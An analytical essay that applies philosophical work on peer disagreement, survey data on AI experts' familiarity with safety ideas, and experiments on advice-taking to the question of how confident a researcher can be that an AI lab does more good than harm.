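Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether AI experts who doubt the danger know the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth responded. Of the 111 people in the sample, about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study.

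The respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The safety ideas were the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values reliably), scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people), instrumental convergence (the tendency of intelligent agents to seek things like self-preservation, whatever their main goal) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed).

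| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

(Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard of* instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

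Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future AIs will have no goals of their own, humans can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. The first group wanted advanced AI sooner and knew less about safety research. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

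Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than from disagreement with the arguments. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who find the danger plausible may also go on to read more about it. Field asked each participant to read one of four short articles, three of which were warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story, and none of them changed opinions much. One article may be too little to make up for years of not reading about the subject, but the result doesn't support the idea that information would bring the two groups together.

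The sample of safety researchers is also tiny. Their nine average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. And not knowing a term doesn't make somebody incompetent, since 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. The safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

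Field didn't ask whether safety work is net positive. The closest statement in the survey was that it "often slows important progress and wastes time", and only 17% agreed. Industry respondents rejected it more firmly than safety researchers. So most experts who think the risks are overstated don't seem to regard safety research as a nuisance. Critics who worry about capability externalities have the opposite complaint, that safety research speeds up progress.

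Field's results therefore justify giving less weight to AI experts who dismiss the danger without having encountered the arguments for it. They don't justify discounting Soares or Mowshowitz, who know those arguments thoroughly and criticise the labs because they accept them. A young interpretability researcher who supports safety work may also know all four of Field's terms but nothing about how her employer lobbies on AI laws. Asking people to state the best argument against their own view is a fairer test than asking them to define instrumental convergence, and it works for both sides.

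### Interest, track record and private information

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things that can help an outsider recognise an expert: the expert's arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments such as formal credentials, the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record.

People's interests are often easy to discover without taking a view on the lab. Many employees of AI companies would lose money or friends if they concluded that their employer was making the world worse. Their opinions still carry some information, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee would publicly call her company net positive 95% of the time if it was and 80% of the time if it wasn't. Her praise should multiply a listener's odds that the company is net positive by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a credence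 of 0.50 to 0.54. If she called the company net negative, the odds should be multiplied by 0.05/0.20, or a quarter, and the credence would fall from 0.50 to 0.20. Carlsmith's admission that he is less sure of Anthropic than he would like to be deserves attention for this reason.

The same reasoning applies to critics. A nonprofit that raises money by warning about AI companies benefits when they look dangerous, so its praise for one of them would be stronger evidence than its criticism. A critic whose friends all think working at a lab is shameful would also risk their disapproval if she changed her mind.

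Some people form their opinion before they have a stake in it. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they already thought the company did good, so their salaries didn't create that belief. But this also makes a poll of employees a poor guide to whether the company does good, since people who thought otherwise mostly didn't apply. Signatures on an open letter have the same weakness, because people who disagree with it mostly don't sign.

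Companies also influence which opinions reach the public. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Someone who wants to know what lab employees think should therefore ask them in private.

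Track records would be the best guide, but researchers can compare only predictions about narrower questions than whether safety work helps or harms, and both sides have made wrong predictions. Some supporters of Anthropic relied on its promise to pause even if other labs did not, but Anthropic later dropped that promise. Any critic who predicted that no leading lab would delay a model for safety reasons had been proved wrong by the autumn of 2026.

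A few such predictions aren't enough to rank two people. If one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and each makes 20 predictions, the weaker one will do at least as well as the stronger about three times in ten. Counting the disputed question as one of a colleague's misses would violate Independence.

Private information can be a reason to give a colleague's view more weight as well as less. An Anthropic employee may know how the company's leaders behaved when a safety measure threatened to cost them money, but be unable to share what she knows. Her view on whether the company will accept losses for safety probably deserves more weight than an outsider's, although she has a personal stake. She has no such advantage on whether Google would slow down if Anthropic did. A critic who works with legislators may know things about lobbying that she doesn't.

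A person's private insight may not settle a disagreement, because the other person may have one too. Some philosophers defend holding firm on the grounds that a person may have an insight that she can't put into words. But in an example by Richard Feldman, two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window, and one seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the lawn while the other sees nobody. Neither can show the other what they see, and Feldman thinks that both should become much less confident.

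People also know more about their own sincerity and state of mind than about anyone else's. Christensen imagines two diners who have each worked out the bill several times, on paper and with a calculator, and still have different answers. Each can remain nearly as confident as before. Two careful people should almost never end up in that position, so one of them is probably joking, lying or badly confused, and each can rule this out more easily for herself than for her friend. If they had each done the sum once in their heads, the most likely explanation would be an ordinary mistake, which neither could rule out for herself. Judging an AI lab is much more like the mental arithmetic, because intelligent people often make honest mistakes about it.

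### When ten critics are not ten opinions

Suppose that ten critics of a lab formed their view by reading the same essay and discussing it with one another on a forum, and now all give the same argument. If the essay is wrong, all ten are probably wrong. The previous calculations gave each colleague one vote, so they would count the essay ten times.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of overlap, which they use, for example, when a survey includes several people from one household. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If everybody's errors are typically the same size, the variance of the average of *n* opinions (its expected squared error, if the errors have no common bias) is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of a single opinion. For *m* unrelated opinions, it is 1/*m* times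 as large. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated opinions that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With *r* = 0.5, ten critics count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

A group of critics whose opinions have a correlation of *r* never counts for more than 1/*r* independent people, however large it grows. At a correlation of 0.5, ninety more critics add hardly anything to the first ten.

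This can change the answer when a researcher pools her colleagues' views. Suppose ten critics have a credence of 0.3 that a lab is net positive and three supporters have 0.7. With one vote each, the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.39. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the supporters reached their views separately, the critics count as 1.8 people and the supporters as 3, and the result is 0.55. But if the supporters all work for the lab, and their errors have the same correlation, they count as only 1.5. The result is then 0.48. (These sums treat the errors of one group as unrelated to those of the other.)

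Supporters of AI safety work have overlapping social, professional and funding ties. According to Transformer, nearly all safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends, colleagues or partners in each other's offices or at the frontier labs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes much of the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

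The critics have much the same intellectual background as the supporters. Many of the most prominent safety researchers say Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings influenced their decision to join the field. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Soares, now criticizes Anthropic. Supporters and critics who were influenced by the same essays could share the same mistakes about how dangerous AI is, so their agreement on that point should count for less than if they had formed their views independently. A researcher who consults only these two groups won't discover such a mistake, which is a reason to listen to critics who reject the field's premises altogether.

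Nobody has measured *r* for these groups, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Because *r* is the correlation between people's errors, agreement alone doesn't show that it is high. Ten people who add up a bill separately will mostly agree because they are mostly right. It helps to ask colleagues where they first met an argument and whether they have tried to refute it. Someone who spent a month looking for holes in the famous essay and found none has added some evidence, even if they end up repeating its argument.

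### Division as a sign of immaturity

The depth of the disagreement among experts may itself be evidence about how mature their field is. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for founding modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. By contrast, they say, practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic. They conclude that AI is an immature field, because experts in a mature one don't disagree this much about how a machine works.

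Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding how it works. But AI companies train systems they don't understand, and those systems get more capable every year. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could somehow grow ever larger bombs while still disagreeing about how the bombs worked.

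They concede that the division among experts doesn't prove their thesis, and tell readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves. The comparison with physics is also imperfect. Three laureates are a very small sample, and the authors guessed that physicists would be nearly unanimous rather than polling them. The physicists would have been judging the effects of weapons, while AI experts are predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet.

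If the field is immature, everyone in it deserves less trust, including the researcher herself and the people who warn of extinction. This makes no difference when a researcher with a credence of 0.8 disagrees with an equally reliable colleague at 0.2, since they still meet at 0.5. It matters more when most colleagues agree. If eight out of ten think a lab is net positive, that is strong evidence when experts in the field are usually right, but much weaker evidence when their judgement is little better than chance.

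The immaturity of AI science doesn't favour either side in the argument over labs. Critics can say that nobody should be building systems they understand so poorly, and that a company's concern for safety doesn't change this. Supporters can say that poor understanding is why safety research near the frontier is so valuable. A mature science of AI wouldn't settle the whole dispute either, because much of it is about people. Better theories of neural networks might show how hard it is to make AI safe, but they wouldn't show what Anthropic's rivals would have done without it.

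## When may a researcher hold to their own judgement?

Suppose the researcher at 0.8 has looked into her colleague's record, interests and sources, and still thinks he is as good a judge of the lab as she is. He is at 0.2, so on the equal weight view they should both move to 0.5. Many philosophers think this is too much to require. They have several arguments that a person may keep some or all of her confidence, and these differ a good deal in how much this researcher could keep.

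### Reading the evidence correctly

The case for equal weight starts from the symmetry between two equally clever and equally well-informed people. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, replies that this symmetry can end once they assess the evidence, because one may judge it correctly and the other may not. The researcher can think her colleague misread the evidence this time and still regard him as her equal, just as a chess player can beat someone of equal skill. On this view, which philosophers call the right reasons view, whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep her credence, and the other person should adopt it.

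Kelly also argues that it shouldn't matter how many people hold an opinion. He takes Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that has long divided philosophers, and imagines a world where the existing arguments happen to have persuaded everyone of the same side. He thinks a student who has studied all those arguments should reach the same conclusion in either world. If so, a real opponent gives her no more reason for doubt than an imaginary one with the same arguments.

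Justin answers with a calculation from the philosopher Brandon Carey. Two copy-editors count the mistakes in 100 articles. They agree on 90 articles and are right on 80 of those. They disagree on the other 10, and each is right on half of them. Before comparing notes, an editor should be 0.85 confident in her count, because she is right on 85 articles. (Justin says 0.8, which leaves out the five where she is right and her colleague is wrong.) The mere possibility that her colleague will disagree shouldn't change her confidence, because he could disagree on any article. If he does disagree, the article is one of the 10, so her confidence should fall to 0.5.

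Jonathan Matheson defends equal weight but also takes merely possible disagreement seriously. In a book discussed in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he argues that a person should be less confident if she has good reason to think that someone with the same evidence could very well have disagreed. He and Kelly both think real and possible disagreement can matter equally, but Matheson concludes that both should worry us.

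The right reasons view gives the researcher no way to tell whether she may keep her view. Two chess players can both see a checkmate, but nothing comparable shows who has read the evidence about a lab correctly. If the evidence supports 0.8, she should stay there and her colleague should join her. If it supports 0.2, she should join him, and if it supports 0.5, they are both wrong. Kelly admits that people are extremely fallible about what their evidence supports and that working this out is often hard. He thinks real opponents are useful because people tend to underrate a case until they meet someone who believes it. His view therefore gives the researcher a reason to reread the evidence, but no reason to expect that she will turn out to be right.

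Michael Titelbaum defended the right reasons view in 2015. According to Weintraub's *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, Titelbaum denies that anyone can justifiably believe a mistaken principle of reasoning. His claim is easier to accept about logic, where a careful person might work out the answer alone, than about what a lab's rivals would have done without the lab.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Kelly later rejected the idea that someone who has judged the evidence correctly may ignore her peers. He imagines a mathematician who has a sound proof of a famous conjecture, but whose colleagues each independently tell her it contains a mistake. It would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain once the whole profession has rejected the proof. Kelly infers that she should already have lost a little confidence after the first colleague.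 Otherwise she could forget each conversation before the next and end up as certain as she began. He compares her with someone who reasons flawlessly while drunk but still has reason to doubt the result.

### Counting the evidence as well as the opinions

Kelly later defended the total evidence view, on which a reasonable response to disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the two people's opinions. He uses the same pair of credences, 0.8 and 0.2, and supposes that the evidence in fact supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, both people must move to 0.5, even the one who had judged the evidence correctly. Their new credence then depends only on their original opinions, not on the evidence.

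Kelly thinks the equal weight view leads to absurd results. Suppose the evidence about a lab supports a credence of only 0.3, but two researchers overrate it, one at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they split the difference, they arrive at 0.8, and Kelly says a defender of equal weight must call this credence reasonable, even though neither researcher read the evidence well. He also compares opinions with litmus paper. A red strip is evidence of acid because strips tend to turn red in acid, and a colleague's opinion is evidence because he tends to be right. Kelly sees no reason why the researchers' opinions should count for everything and the original evidence for nothing.

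Christensen replies, as he does about Independence, that someone can respond properly to a colleague and still be at fault for misreading the evidence. Kelly objects that once the two people in his first example have both moved to a credence of 0.5, they have the same total evidence and credence, so it would be odd to call one of them reasonable and the other not. But calling only one of them reasonable isn't obviously absurd, since two students can write the same answer in an exam when only one of them has worked it out properly.

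A greater difficulty is that the researcher can apply the total evidence view only by judging what the evidence supports. Her colleague disputes that judgement, and her credence of 0.8 already reflects it. If she averages the two credences and then raises the result because the evidence still looks good to her, she counts her own reading of it twice, as Adam would have done with the leaves of the oak.

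Kelly doesn't give a formula, but he expects the reasonable credence to lie between 0.5 and whatever the evidence alone supports, because two opposite opinions together give some reason to be undecided. If the evidence about the lab supports 0.8, both researchers should end somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. Feldman (2009) goes further and holds that the only true general rule for responding to disagreement is that people should follow their evidence.

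The total evidence view gives the original evidence more influence when there is a lot of it. A proof is about as strong as evidence can be, so one sceptical colleague should not lower the mathematician's confidence much. The evidence about whether a lab helps or harms includes guesses about what investors, rivals and governments would have done without it. Weintraub quotes an earlier remark by Feldman that in hard cases "our evidence is decidedly modest to begin with". If that is true of labs, the two opinions should have most of the influence, and the resulting probability will be close to 0.5.

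Peers' opinions should also count for more as the number of peers grows. Kelly imagines an infinite number of peers who judge the same evidence independently and divide evenly. He thinks they should all suspend judgement, even if the evidence favours one side. But AI researchers don't judge labs independently, so the opinions of a large group of them should count for less against the original evidence than those of Kelly's peers.

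The total evidence view can therefore help the researcher defend her own judgement if she can point to strong evidence for it. The current evidence about labs supports at most a modest lean, towards whichever side it actually favours.

### Private insight

Peers may still have different evidence after a long conversation. Croce attributes to Peter van Inwagen the idea that a person can have a special insight, such as an intuition, that supports her belief even though she can't communicate it. For example, a researcher who has spent years in meetings with a lab's leaders may have a sense of how they would behave under pressure that she can't explain to her colleague.

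Her colleague may have an insight too, as with the two people looking for the dean on the lawn. In the Syndicate discussion, Diego Machuca thinks an onlooker should see this symmetry, and so should the two of them once they realise that each has private information.

The researcher's insight helped to produce her 0.8, as her peer's helped to produce his 0.2. To give hers extra weight, she would need a reason to think it is better than his. If her hunches about people have usually proved right and his haven't, that is a good reason, but then he isn't her equal on this question. Private insight does not by itself justify moving away from 0.5.

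The case is different when one researcher has seen something that the other has only heard about. Chad Bogosian thinks that people with direct experience may reasonably believe what they saw, while people who rely on good testimony may reasonably believe what they heard. An employee could therefore be firm about what she saw her managers do, but their conduct is only part of the question of whether the lab does more good than harm.

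### Trusting oneself

David Enoch's argument doesn't require the researcher to have evidence that her colleague lacks. As Justin describes it, Enoch (2010) holds that people can't help starting from their own beliefs when they decide what to think. A stranger would compare the researcher's opinion with her colleague's, but from her own point of view she is comparing the fact that the lab is net positive with his belief that it isn't. She may therefore treat the disagreement as a sign that he has made a mistake. Enoch says she should become less confident about the lab and about both people's reliability, but should lose more confidence in his than in her own.

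Elga's horse-race example was meant to show that it is absurd to favour yourself in every disagreement, since you would end up convinced that you are the better judge. Enoch accepts this consequence. He thinks that if people could trust their own minds only as far as their track records justified, they would soon have to doubt nearly everything, which he considers worse.

Justin replies that a person can trust her abilities in general while taking seriously a sign that she has just made a mistake. Knowing that we sometimes get arithmetic wrong is no reason to stop doing sums, but if a friend gets a different answer, we have reason to doubt that particular sum.

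Justin also accuses Enoch of counting the disagreement twice, once as a sign that the researcher may be wrong and again as a sign that her colleague is. This criticism seems too strong, because a single disagreement can make both people less trustworthy. Before the two copy-editors compare notes, each has a 15% chance of being wrong about an article. Once they disagree, each has a 50% chance. But the disagreement reduces trust in both by the same amount, and nothing in the example supports trusting one less than the other.

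If the two researchers really are equally reliable, favouring their own opinions makes them less accurate on average. If both move to 0.5, each has a squared error, the measure used for Adam and Beatrice, of 0.25, whether or not the lab is net positive. If they move only part of the way, to 0.7 and 0.3, their errors are 0.09 and 0.49, an average of 0.29. If they stay at 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.34. Moving part of the way therefore adds 0.04 to the average error, less than half the 0.09 added by not moving at all.

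Self-trust could justify the researcher in ending with a credence of 0.6 or 0.7, though Enoch offers no general way to choose the number. Her colleague may lean towards 0.3 or 0.4 on the same grounds. She can see her lean as an unavoidable part of having a point of view, but that doesn't make it any more likely to be right than his.

### More than one reasonable answer

Perhaps the evidence allows more than one credence. Kelly imagines two people with the same evidence, one at 0.7 and the other slightly lower, who each accepted before they met that the other's credence was also reasonable. Neither learns anything worrying when they meet, so it seems wrong to insist that both must change their credence. Kelly thinks a defender of equal weight has to deny that this situation is possible. The defender would need to accept the uniqueness thesis, on which any body of evidence supports exactly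 one rational credence in a given claim. The opposing view is called permissivism.

The uniqueness thesis is very strict. Many Bayesians think any consistent set of starting credences is rational, and Kelly says that even stricter Bayesians usually allow more than one set.

Starting points seem to matter in arguments about AI. Christiano and Oliver, for example, disagreed about ChatGPT partly because Oliver thinks chance plays a larger role in technology. A permissivist could say that both outlooks are reasonable and that the two men may keep disagreeing without either having made a mistake.

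The researchers at 0.8 and 0.2 are much further apart than the people in Kelly's example. Their odds are 4 and ¼, which differ by a factor of 16. If they agree on how strongly the shared evidence supports each side, their starting odds must have differed by the same factor. For example, if the evidence doubled the odds that the lab is net positive, the researcher now at 0.8 started at about 0.67 and the one now at 0.2 started at about 0.11. A permissivist who wants to approve of both has to accept a very wide range of starting points.

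Justin's reply works even if the range is that wide. He says conciliation concerns accuracy, not rationality. Two people with different starting credences may both be rational, but if the lab is net positive, 0.8 is much closer to the truth than 0.2. A researcher who wants an accurate credence still has to ask whether she or her colleague is more likely to be near the truth, and she has already granted that they are equally likely. Weintraub also accepts Christensen's argument that disagreement can be evidence of a mistake even when the evidence allows several answers.

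Permissivism lets a researcher at 0.8 and her colleague at 0.7 disagree without either having to think that something has gone wrong. She can also use it to answer the charge that 0.8 is irrational when her colleague is at 0.2. But he can use it to defend 0.2, and if she thinks that equally reasonable people could have ended up at either number, her 0.8 may depend more on her starting point than on the facts about the lab.

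### Beliefs that are very well supported

According to Croce, Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view matches the equal weight view when a person's belief wasn't strongly justified to begin with. If the belief was strongly justified, the person may keep it and conclude that the other person isn't a peer on this question. For example, if a friend at dinner denies that 3 + 3 = 6, or says that somebody plainly sitting at the table isn't there, the only sensible explanation is that the friend is wrong.

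Critics of Lackey's view argue that strong support can't protect a belief when the doubt is about the reasoning behind it. In one of Justin's examples, a pilot works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and is 99% confident. Her co-pilot points out that at their altitude they are at moderate risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. Pilots with hypoxia get sums like this right only half the time. Justin says her confidence doesn't justify dismissing the warning, since she may be confident only because of the hypoxia.

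She should still give her earlier confidence some weight. If we assume, for illustration, that the risk of hypoxia is 30%, her credence should be 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

Justin also thinks that conciliation can handle extreme cases without relying on Lackey's view. He imagines an editor, Rory, who has just read an article about the Black Death when a colleague tells her the plague never happened. Rory regards him as her equal on common historical knowledge. Justin's narrower version of Independence requires her to set aside only her reasoning from that common knowledge, so she may still rely on the article. He leaves open what she should do if her colleague has read it too. By the same principle, if two researchers are equals on machine learning but only one has followed the lab's lobbying, that researcher may use this extra knowledge to discount the other's opinion.

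No verdict on whether a lab is net positive is nearly as well supported as 3 + 3 = 6, and the people who know these questions best usually don't claim otherwise. Linch's rough ceiling for any longtermist project was 60 or 70%, and Carlsmith had doubts about Anthropic even as he joined it. A credence of 0.8 can be extremely well supported, such as the credence that a ball drawn from a bag of eight white balls and two black ones will be white. But nobody who had seen into the bag would put the chance of white at 0.2.

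Lackey's view does let the researcher hold to some narrower beliefs. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on R-Judge. If a colleague denied either, the researcher could keep her belief and show him the policy or the arithmetic. But her belief about whether the lab does more good than harm also depends on much weaker judgements about rivals, lawmakers and the difficulty of making AI safe. On that question, Lackey's view implies that she should give her colleague's judgement equal weight. A critic who is certain that the lab does harm should do the same.

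### Does conciliation defeat itself?

At the end of his early paper, Kelly admits that many people he respects reject his view that disagreement is not a good reason for doubt. He finds this unsettling, but on his view it gives him no reason to change his mind. Defenders of equal weight can't answer their opponents so easily. Able philosophers reject their view too, so by their own rule they seem to have to split the difference about it, which means giving up much of their confidence that splitting the difference is correct.

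Weintraub reports that Elga (2010) solved this by arguing that people should split the difference about everything except how to respond to disagreement. Elga borrowed an example from the philosopher David Lewis (not the Lewis who defends modesty) about a consumer magazine that rates consumer magazines. If it recommends one of its rivals, nobody can consistently follow all of its advice. Elga concluded that any basic rule about what to believe has to be dogmatic about its own correctness.

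Weintraub is not persuaded. She grants that a rule may need to recommend itself, but she says a magazine that rates magazines can call itself the best only if it comes out best by the tests it applies to the others. The equal weight view seems to fail its own test. She also doubts that a rule is basic if its defenders argue for it at length. Christensen adds that nothing about this topic protects him from his usual mistakes, so he has no more right to ignore able opponents here than anywhere else.

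John Pittard gives a different reason for staying firm. Suppose someone who believes in giving a peer's view equal weight disagrees with an opponent who never moves. She can defer to his view by becoming less confident in her own, or defer to his way of reasoning by not moving. Pittard argues that the two responses are equally deferential, so she may choose the second. Weintraub objects that keeping her view affects how she will handle every later disagreement, while she copies her opponent's reasoning only once.

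Christensen himself answers that a researcher can split the difference about the lab while suspecting that doing so is irrational. He thinks this uncomfortable combination can sometimes be reasonable, for example when the opponent objects to equal weight out of a preference for intellectual independence over accuracy. The researcher could then doubt that 0.5 is the rational credence without doubting that it is the most accurate. Weintraub replies that this doesn't help when two people care only about accuracy but disagree about how far to adjust their credences.

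Weintraub's proposal is that the researcher should settle how much she trusts the rule before she uses it, as a driver who suspects her brakes checks them before she sets off. She takes the method from Matt Weiner. Suppose the researcher was certain of equal weight and her opponent is certain that nobody should ever move. Let *c* be her new credence in equal weight. If equal weight is right, she should go halfway from 1 to her opponent's 0, which is ½. If he is right, she should stay at 1. Giving these two answers the weights *c* and 1 − *c*, she needs

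c = c × ½ + (1 − c) × 1

which gives *c* = ⅔. Some critics say she should now compromise with him again, and then again, until she has no confidence in equal weight left. Weintraub answers that she has already taken his opinion into account, and that reading the same newspaper twice doesn't provide more news.

Few people should be certain of a philosophical theory in the first place. If the researcher's credence in equal weight started at *x* and her opponent's at *y*, the stable value is

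c = 2x / (x − y + 2)

With *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0, she ends at about 0.57.

If a researcher starts at 0.8 and her colleague at 0.2, equal weight would move her to 0.5, and never moving would leave her at 0.8. If she gives equal weight a credence of ⅔ and never moving the rest, she ends at ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.60. If she gives equal weight 0.57, she ends at about 0.63. Under the self-defeat objection, she therefore keeps some of her original confidence. A colleague who reasoned in the same way would end at 0.40 or 0.37. These figures assume an extreme rival to equal weight, since Weintraub thinks that perhaps nobody holds that people should never move. A more moderate rival would leave the researcher closer to 0.5.

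Justin begins his defence by dividing the conciliatory view into four claims. The definition of peers and the claim that their beliefs deserve equal weight are specifically about disagreement. The other two, Independence and what he calls First-Order Import, apply to all higher-order evidence, including a warning about hypoxia. First-Order Import is the claim that evidence about one's own reliability should change one's belief about the original question.

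Justin argues that many well-known objections to the conciliatory view, including self-defeat, are objections to First-Order Import, the principle that evidence about how reliable a person's thinking is should change their beliefs about the question itself. Anyone who thinks a pilot should become less confident in her calculations on learning that the altitude may be impairing her judgement has accepted this principle, and has to decide how to respond to the philosophers who reject it. He thinks that if the principle is true, the conciliatory view probably follows. So if a researcher would be less sure of her verdict on learning that she had read all the papers after a sleepless night, she should also be less sure on learning that an equally able colleague disagrees.

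This shows that many theories share the problem, but it doesn't remove it. Justin also answers the latest version of the problem, which Dixon published in 2024. Dixon argues that peers who disagree should suspend judgement, and since peers disagree about conciliation, they should suspend judgement about that too. Any defence of conciliation would fail in the same way, since some peers would reject it. Justin replies that people who average their credences needn't end up undecided. If five peers give conciliation a credence of 0.8 and one gives it 0.1, the average is 0.68.

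He claims only that such a case is possible. He also writes that the view has had a largely negative reception, which makes it doubtful that the case is actual. The objection is still a serious reason to be less than certain of equal weight, but it would not give the researcher a reason to become surer about the lab than she was before she met her colleague.

### Firm confidence or a modest lean

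Only the right reasons view and permissivism could let the researcher stay at 0.8. The right reasons view allows it if she has read the evidence correctly, which she and her colleague dispute. Permissivism allows it if both of their starting points were reasonable, in which case her colleague may also stay at 0.2. Neither view gives her grounds to tell someone else that the lab is probably net positive and that her colleague's opinion can be ignored.

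Self-trust and some doubt about equal weight support a modest lean towards the researcher's own view, to around 0.6. The total evidence view also supports a modest lean if the evidence does favour the lab, though she could be leaning the wrong way without knowing it. Private insight and the justificationist view give her no reason to move from 0.5 unless she knows something important that her colleague doesn't, or has much stronger evidence than anyone has yet published. The same applies to the critic at 0.2, who may lean towards thinking that the lab does harm but has no more right to be sure of it.

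## Do discussion and averaging improve judgement in practice?

The arguments about moving towards a colleague's view rely mostly on hypothetical people and invented numbers. Psychologists have also studied how real people respond to someone else's estimate, usually on questions with known answers, so that they can check whether moving towards it improved accuracy.

### Guessing when the Suez Canal opened

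Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. A computer then showed each student their own answer next to another student's, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and asked for a final estimate. Students earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

Yaniv measured how far they moved. If *i* is the initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate, then

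weight of advice = (f − i) / (a − i)

Students scored 0 for ignoring the advice, 1 for adopting it, and 0.5 for moving halfway towards it. The average score was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5.

In Yaniv's sample question, a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, then learns that someone else said 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so meeting halfway would put the student within two years of the right answer. Moving 27% of the way gives 1885, which is 16 years out, compared with 36 for the first guess. Advice also made the students as a group more accurate, though less than it could have.

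*Seeking advice* calls the underweighting of other people's estimates the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already reported it in three studies. Participants could tell good advice from bad but discounted both. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, participants saw two, four or eight other opinions and heavily discounted the ones far from their own. This is sometimes sensible, because a very different answer may be a mistake. But if a researcher thinks the probability that safety work helps is 0.8, and she listens to her colleagues at 0.7 but ignores the one at 0.2, she will rarely find out when she is wrong.

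Larger groups also improve people's judgement less than they should. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Participants in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones, but took little notice of group size when they revised their own estimates.

Yaniv attributes the bias toward one's own opinion to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. If that fully explained the bias, it might be partly excusable, and it should fade once two people have explained their reasons to each other. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* casts doubt on this explanation. Participants tended to average two other people's estimates, but when one of the estimates was their own, they often ignored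 the other, even though they got the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. Neither better access to one's own reasons nor a belief in one's own superiority adequately explained the result.

These experiments suggest that a researcher who feels she has already given her colleague's view the weight it deserves has probably given it too little. They don't refute the philosophers who defend holding firm, because a habit can be justified.

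Even a small adjustment is worth making, though. If the researchers at 0.8 and 0.2 each moved 27% of the way toward the other's estimate, they would end at about 0.64 and 0.36, and would get nearly four fifths of the accuracy gain they could get by meeting at 0.5.

### When choosing beats averaging

Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people revising an estimate in light of someone else's mostly either choose one of the two numbers or average them. They compared these strategies using a model that accounts for how much more accurate one person is than the other, how likely people are to identify the more accurate person, and how much the two opinions overlap. Averaging performed better, which they describe as surprising.

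Averaging helps when people err in opposite directions, as with the jar of sweets. If the true answer is 100 and two people say 80 and 130, they are wrong by 20 and 30, but their average is wrong by only 5. If they say 120 and 130, their average is wrong by 25, which is no better on average than picking one of the two answers at random.

Choosing one person's judgement works better than averaging if that person is much more accurate and it is obvious who that is. The table shows how often someone would need to pick the more accurate person for choosing to have a lower expected squared error than averaging, assuming neither person has a systematic bias.

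| Size of the worse judge's typical error | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the better judge's | Averaging always wins | 85% |
| 2 times | 92% | 75% |
| 3 times | 81% | 72% |

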